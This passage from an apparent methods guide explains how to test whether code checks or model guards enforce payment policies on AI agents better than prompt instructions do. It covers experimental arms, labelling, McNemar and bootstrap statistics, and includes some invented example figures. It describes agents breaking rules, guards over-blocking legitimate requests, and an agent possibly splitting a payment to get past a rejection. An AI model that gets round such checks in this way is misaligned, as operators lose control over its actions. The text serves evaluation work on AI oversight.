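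Finally, testers can inject faults by deliberately breaking the conditions that enforcement depends on. They can start the agent with an empty policy folder, give the program an outdated customer record, make the check crash halfway through, or open a second route to the bank that bypasses the check. According to Microsoft's documentation, the toolkit should allow every action if no policies are loaded in the default mode, but deny an action if an error occurs while a policy is being evaluated. Tests can show whether the toolkit behaves this way and whether anyone would notice the missing policies.

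The overall violation rate must include the rate under a fault, weighted by the probability of that fault. Suppose the policy files fail to load on one day in 200, and the agent then breaks a rule in 20% of the inviting runs. The long-run violation rate is 0.1% of inviting runs, even if enforcement is perfect on the other 199 days. Lowering that figure requires a start-up check that stops the agent from running without its policies. Microsoft has planned only part of this feature and is building a warning.

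## How to design and report a comparison

Suppose the bill-paying company already has the $500 rule in its agent's prompt and is deciding whether to add a code check. The published studies used other agents, tools and policies, so the company runs its own experiment. Most of the choices that determine whether anyone can interpret the result come before the first run. (All the company's figures in this section are invented.)

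### Choosing the arms

The full experiment has five arms.

| Arm | Policy in the prompt | What checks each call |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | No | Nothing |
| Prompt only | Yes | Nothing |
| Code only | No | A program |
| Prompt plus code | Yes | A program |
| Prompt plus guard | Yes | A second model |

The company mainly needs to compare the prompt alone with the prompt plus code, because the difference is what the code check adds to the instruction the agent already has. If it can run only two arms, it should run these.

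The arm with no policy shows whether the tasks lead to violations at all. If an agent that hasn't been told the limit exceeds it in only 3 of 200 tasks, the bills are too small for the test to distinguish between the other arms. The drop in violations from this arm to the prompt-only arm is the effect of the instruction.

In the code-only arm, the agent learns about the limit only when the check rejects a payment. Executed violations should be about as rare as with prompt plus code, since the same program checks payments in both arms. The arms may still differ in attempted violations, wasted calls and bills paid. These differences show whether the company could take a well-enforced rule out of a crowded prompt, a question the FORGE experiments left open.

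Comparing the guard with the code check tests a model's judgment against a fixed program, provided that both examine the same calls and send the same message after a rejection. An extra arm that puts the text of the rejection message in the prompt and enforces nothing would be easy to add. FORGE's drug-label test lacked such an arm. If violations fall as far in that arm as with the code check, the company could start by rewriting its prompt.

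In the arms without a check, the program can still run silently and log each attempt it would have blocked. This log can't replace the count of violations, because it omits violations that the encoded rules miss.

### Equal conditions and a good prompt

All arms should use the same model version, tools, tasks, simulated users and turn limit. The company should also alternate between arms instead of finishing one before starting the next, in case the provider updates the model halfway through.

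Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, give a checklist for tests in which agents act. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found task flaws in seven, scoring flaws in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten. The checklist includes clearing all data from one task before the next begins. In the company's test, a payment left over from an earlier run could lead the agent to treat a bill as already paid.

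*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, to get steadier results. Doing so changes the behaviour under test and can turn small differences between questions into large ones. For example, a model that answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time at the normal setting may, at temperature zero, always answer the first correctly and never the second.

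The arms also need access to the same facts. If the code check converts pounds to dollars, the agent in the prompt-only arm needs a tool that returns the exchange rate. Otherwise the experiment partly measures the effect of missing information, as in Wu and Gong's tests with hidden document restrictions.

A competent prompt states the limit, its exceptions and what the agent should do with a bill that exceeds it. The agent should also see the rule when the rule applies. In *ST-WebAgentBench*, a benchmark of 375 tasks in web-based business software, Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) added the active policies to every observation the agent received, so it saw them before each action. The company can easily do the same. It should also give the prompt's author as much time to revise the wording on practice tasks as the programmer gets to debug the check.

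The prompt should contain the company's whole policy, even if the experiment is mainly about one rule. The agents that Levy and colleagues tested completed 18.2% of tasks without a violation when one policy applied, but only 7.1% when more than five did. Some of this decline is unavoidable, since every extra rule is another chance to fail. But the decline suggests that testing with only one rule in the prompt would make prompting look better than it will be in use.

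Practice tasks must not reappear in the test, even in a different form. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) describes such a leak in a set of school maths problems generated from templates at three difficulty levels. An early analysis split the templates at each level into a practice set and a test set. Easy and hard templates often came from the same original question, so most of the roughly 35 questions behind the practice set were also behind the test set. The company would make the same mistake if it practised on the plumber's $900 invoice and tested on a $950 version of it.

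### Labels that don't depend on the enforcer

The labels must come from the written policy, not the encoded rules, so the company asks two accountants who have not seen the code to list the acceptable payments for each task before any run. After the runs, the accountants compare the bank records with their list.

Zhu and colleagues recommend listing every final state that a correct run could produce and also checking parts of the system that the task should not change. If a bill can be paid today or on its due date, the test should accept either. A test that checks only the payment would miss the error if an agent paid the right amount but overwrote the supplier's address.

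The final state doesn't show whether an agent followed a rule about order or consent, so scoring such rules requires a log of actions. Levy and colleagues use both the final state and a log. To check whether an agent asked for consent, their scorer compares its message with a required wording. An agent that asks clearly in other words could therefore be wrongly marked as breaking the rule, an error that a human reviewer would notice.

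If a language model does the labelling, the company needs evidence that its labels match human labels and stay consistent when it labels the same run again. The labeller, whether human or model, shouldn't know which arm a run came from. Rejection messages reveal the arm, so the company can provide only a list of executed actions and the facts needed to judge them.

Agreement between labellers can look high simply because violations are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

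κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose the two accountants each mark ten of 200 runs as violations, and eight of those runs are the same. They agree on 196 runs, or 98%. But two people who marked ten runs each at random would agree on 90.5%, so κ is only 0.79. Shang and colleagues report the same 98% agreement between a reviewer and PolicyGym's existing labels on 100 episodes. Those episodes were split evenly between the two labels, so chance agreement was only 50% and κ was 0.96. In both disagreements, the reviewer accepted an episode that the benchmark counted as a violation.

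The kappa is high partly because PolicyGym had already removed cases that were hard to judge. The company should keep such cases, have a third person settle them, and report how many there were. If two accountants can't agree on whether a payment breaks the policy, the policy probably needs rewriting before anyone turns it into code.

Before the real runs, the company can test its scoring with three scripted agents. One follows the correct solution and should get full marks, another breaks every rule and should get a violation on every task that invites one, and the third does nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. It passed these tasks because some requests were impossible by design and the right outcome was an unchanged database. The empty agent also breaks no rules, so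 a comparison based on this scoring would make it look both useful and perfectly safe.

### Comparing systems at a similar over-block rate

A program that blocks every payment has no violations, so the company needs as many legitimate tasks as tasks that invite a violation. Some of the legitimate tasks should be borderline, such as a bill for exactly $500, a bill for 40,000 yen, or two separate $300 invoices from the same supplier that could be mistaken for one split payment. Borderline cases are more common in such a test than in ordinary work, so the company should report their over-block rate separately.

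On PolicyGym's out-of-domain test, the guard that Shang and colleagues trained did better than Claude Haiku 4.5 because it both missed fewer violations and wrongly blocked fewer requests. On the in-domain test, it missed 12 fewer violations than Haiku but stopped 12 more benign episodes, so which did better depends on how harmful a wrongly blocked request is compared with a missed violation.

Many systems have a setting that lets through fewer violations at the expense of blocking more legitimate requests, or the reverse. The company can adjust the guard on the practice tasks until it blocks about as many legitimate requests as the code check does, then run the test without changing the setting. A prompt has no such setting, but the company can try a lenient and a strict wording. If no setting brings the over-block rates close together, the company should report results at several settings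 for each system.

A difference at one setting can disappear at another. Shang and colleagues compared two versions of their guard, one trained on attacks from a fixed list of strategies and the other on attacks from a growing list.

| What stops a call | Training attacks | Violations missed, of 535 | Benign episodes stopped, of 535 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Block" only | Fixed list | 58 | 36 |
| "Block" only | Growing list | 44 | 40 |
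| "Verify" or stricter | Fixed list | 15 | 67 |
| "Verify" or stricter | Growing list | 16 | 67 |

Training on the growing list mostly made the guard more likely to output "block", and an operator could get a similar effect by changing the threshold. When only "block" counts as stopping an episode, this guard caught 15 additional violations, but the other guard had output "verify" for 13 of them. At the stricter setting, where both versions stop the same number of benign episodes, the advantage disappears. Shang and colleagues report this and also state that their main comparison does not match systems on benign rejections.

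### Completion under Policy and the Risk Ratio

Levy and colleagues define two measures that connect violations with useful work. Let C_t be 1 if the agent completes task t and 0 otherwise, and let V_t,d be the number of violations of type d in that task. Completion under Policy (CuP) is the share of the T tasks that the agent completes without any violation:

CuP = (1/T) × Σ_t C_t × [1 if V_t,d = 0 for every d, otherwise 0]

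This is the measure that the NOMOS study calls safe completion. The Risk Ratio for one type of violation is the number of violations divided by the number of policies of that type in the benchmark:

Risk Ratio_d = Σ_t V_t,d / (number of policies of type d)

Levy and colleagues tested three web agents, all running on GPT-4o with the policies in the prompt. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

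| Agent | Tasks completed | CuP | Share of completed tasks lost to violations | Completed without a violation in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 33.8% | 20.0% | 41% | 5% |
| WorkArena Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% | 42% | 3% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 20% | 2% |

WebVoyager lost the smallest share of its completed tasks, but Levy and colleagues say this is because it rarely reached a point where a policy applied. The company should therefore also count the runs in which the agent could have broken the rule.

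CuP gives no credit for a failed task, whether the agent declined it or broke a rule before failing. Operators need to distinguish these cases, so CuP can't replace the violation rate over all runs. The published scores also credit an agent if any of its three attempts succeeds. An agent that breaks a rule in two attempts and completes the task without a violation in the other can still get full credit, even though in real use the first violation would already have happened.

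The last column is closer to what an operator needs, because it requires a good result every time. In the FORGE airline tests by Palumbo and colleagues, enforcement raised GPT-5.2's success rate in a single run by 14.5 percentage points and its estimated chance of success in all four runs by 28 points, from 34.0% to 62.0%. Reporting only the single-run figures would leave out much of the improvement in reliability.

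The Risk Ratio helps identify which rules cause trouble, but readers need to see the counts behind it. Levy and colleagues report 37 violations of user-consent policies by AgentWorkflowMemory, and their benchmark statistics list 322 such policies. Dividing the two gives 0.115, but the paper reports a ratio of 0.44%. Printing the numerator and denominator beside each ratio would show where the discrepancy comes from.

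The Risk Ratio measures how often violations occur, although they describe it as an indicator of severity. It counts an unconfirmed change to a form the same as an unconfirmed deletion of a customer record. The company should define severity levels before the test. It might call a violation minor if the excess is under $100, serious if it is larger but recoverable, and critical if the money has gone to an unknown account. A check that prevents 26 minor violations but lets through one critical one may be less effective than its violation rate suggests.

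The company should report attempted and executed violations separately for each level. If an agent with the $500 rule in its prompt attempts a violation in 16% of the tasks that invite one and executes a violation in 2%, it may need a better prompt as well as a check.

A comparison should report runs that time out separately. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes 55 metrics, each the number of passed cases divided by all cases. A case without a timely response counts as failed, so a slow system can't improve its score by not answering. But an agent that timed out may not have broken any rule, so subtracting the pass rate from 100% doesn't give a violation rate. Leaving these runs out can also mislead, because if an enforcer causes endless retries, its worst runs won't be counted.

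### Analysing the same tasks in two arms

The company runs 200 tasks that invite a violation, once with only the prompt and once with the prompt plus a code check. The agent executes a violation in 30 tasks with the prompt alone and in 4 with the check added. Because both runs use the same tasks, the results can be paired by task in a table.

| | Violation with the check | No violation with the check | Total |
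|---|---|---|---|
| Violation with prompt only | 2 | 28 | 30 |
| No violation with prompt only | 2 | 168 | 170 |
| Total | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The violation rates are 15% and 2%, a difference of 13 percentage points. Only the 30 tasks on which the arms disagree contribute to that difference:

(28 − 2) / 200 = 13.0%

The approximate standard error also comes from the pairs. With b = 28, c = 2 and n = 200, it is

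√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(30 − 3.38) / 200 = 2.58 percentage points

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 7.9 to 18.1 points.

McNemar's exact test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 28 to 2 would be if the check made no difference. In that case, each of the 30 tasks would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of two or fewer heads in 30 tosses is (1 + 30 + 435) / 2³⁰. Doubling it to include equally uneven results in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.0000009, so chance is a very poor explanation for the result.

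Miller recommends paired analysis because it usually gives a narrower interval without requiring more data. Tasks that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other, and comparing task by task removes this shared variation. The gain is small here because the check prevents so many violations that only two tasks have violations in both arms. Treating the arms as separate samples would give an interval of 7.7 to 18.3 points.

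More practically, the table shows which tasks are worth reading. The company should look closely at the two tasks that had a violation only when the check was on. Perhaps the agent paid in pounds in one arm and happened to ask the owner first in the other. But the check may also have rejected a payment and led the agent to split it, in which case the check helped cause the violation. Running the prompt-only arm twice would show how often two identical arms disagree by chance.

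The same analysis applies to the two guards that Shang and colleagues trained. With "block" only, the guard trained on the growing list caught 15 violations that the other missed, and missed one that the other caught (McNemar's test, p = 0.0005). Shang and colleagues caution that their intervals don't measure how much the result would vary if they repeated the training. Similarly, the company's interval doesn't measure how much the result would vary with a different prompt, because the company tested only one prompt by one author.

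Miller bases standard errors on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this works badly with fewer than a few hundred cases. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. When there are no violations, the method gives an interval of zero width. The paper recommends Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian ones for a single rate, and a Bayesian method for paired comparisons.

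The choice of interval method hardly matters for the company's 13-point difference. The bell-curve method gives 7.9 to 18.1 points, and a method for paired data based on Wilson intervals gives 8.0 to 18.6. The choice matters more for the 2% violation rate with the check, where the bell-curve interval is 0.1% to 3.9% and the Wilson interval is 0.8% to 5.0%. The company should use the Wilson interval, because it needs to know the upper end before trusting the agent with money.

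### Repeated runs and related tasks

If the company runs each task five times per arm, it has 1,000 runs in each arm but still only 200 tasks. It can get a fair interval by resampling whole tasks, a form of the bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 tasks at random from the 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, include all its runs from both arms.
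3. Calculate the difference in violation rates.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Drawing individual runs instead would make the interval too narrow. If several tasks come from the same template, the company should draw whole templates. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large after accounting for the shared passages.

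Confidence intervals from resampling whole templates are unreliable when there are few templates. Qiu drew sets of 100 maths problems and found that the standard deviation of the average score across sets was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. For the ten-template sets, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still short of 95%. With 40 programming tasks from a single software project, intervals from resampling by project never contained the true score, because there was only one project to draw.

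Qiu's solution is to estimate from earlier data how similar tasks from one source are, and to widen the interval accordingly. If each source supplies V tasks and ρ is the similarity introduced with the effective sample size, the multiplier is

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

For the maths templates, ρ was 0.74, so ten variants per template make the interval 2.77 times as wide. With this correction, 93 to 98% of intervals from the concentrated sets contained the true score. For tasks from the same software project, ρ was only about 0.04. Suppose the company had written its 200 tasks as ten variants of each of 20 invoices. They would give as much information as about 26 independent tasks if ρ were as high as for the maths templates, and about 150 if it were as low as for the software projects. Qiu's values are for correct answers, not violations, so the company would need a small pilot to estimate ρ for violations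 on its own tasks.

Repeated runs reduce only the variation within a task. In an example from Miller, with yes-or-no scores and questions of evenly spread difficulty, a second run per question cuts the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. After the first few runs, the company reduces the variance more by writing new tasks than by repeating existing ones.

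### How many tasks to run

To plan a comparison, the company needs to decide the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula for paired tasks with one run each becomes

n ≈ 7.85 × (share of tasks on which the arms disagree − difference²) / difference²

In the company's results, the arms disagreed on 15% of tasks and their violation rates differed by 13 percentage points, so about 60 tasks would have been enough. A smaller difference requires far more tasks. If the violation rate were 5% with the prompt alone and 2% with the check added, with 4% of tasks producing a violation only without the check and 1% only with it, the company would need about 430 tasks.

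A test can show that the check helps without being large enough to show that violations are rare. If the agent breaks no rule, 299 independent cases are enough to claim a violation rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and 2,995 are enough to claim a rate below 0.1%. With four violations in 200 tasks, the company can claim that the check prevented most violations on these tasks, but not that the remaining rate is below 1%.

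### A reporting checklist

A report on such an experiment should give:

- who built the enforcer, wrote the tasks, labelled the runs and paid for the test
- the model version, temperature, tools and turn limit
- the full prompt, the encoded rules and the messages that follow a rejection
- which parts of the written policy have no encoded rule, and which routes to an action the enforcer doesn't cover
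- the number of tasks, the number of separate sources behind them and the runs per task
- how many runs gave the agent an opportunity to break a rule, and how many timed out or crashed
- attempted and executed violations by severity, each with its numerator and denominator
- the over-block rate, task success and CuP for every arm, with borderline requests separate
- how the labellers worked, how often they agreed and what κ was
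- when the testers chose any threshold, and on which tasks
- the paired difference, its interval, the method and the unit of resampling

Most of this fits in an appendix. The main result needs only a paragraph, which for the company's experiment could read as follows.

> The agent worked on 200 tasks that invited a violation of the payment policy and 200 legitimate tasks, each based on a different invoice and run once per arm. With the policy in the prompt alone, it executed a violation in 30 of the 200 inviting tasks (15.0%, 95% interval 10.7 to 20.6%). With a code check added, it attempted a violation in 32 and executed one in 4 (2.0%, interval 0.8 to 5.0%). The paired difference was 13.0 percentage points (interval 7.9 to 18.1, McNemar's exact p < 0.001). In 28 tasks the agent executed a violation only without the check, and in 2 only with it. All four violations with the check were payments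 in pounds, which the encoded rule does not cover, and none exceeded the limit by more than $100. Without the check, nine payments exceeded it by more than $1,000. The agent or the check refused a permitted payment in 12 legitimate tasks with the prompt alone and in 14 with the check. The agent completed 178 legitimate tasks without a violation with the prompt alone and 175 with the check. Two accountants who had not seen the code independently labelled 100 of the 400 runs of the inviting tasks and agreed on 98 (κ = 0.89). The company's staff wrote both the check and the tasks. The results apply to one model, one prompt and invoices from a single quarter.
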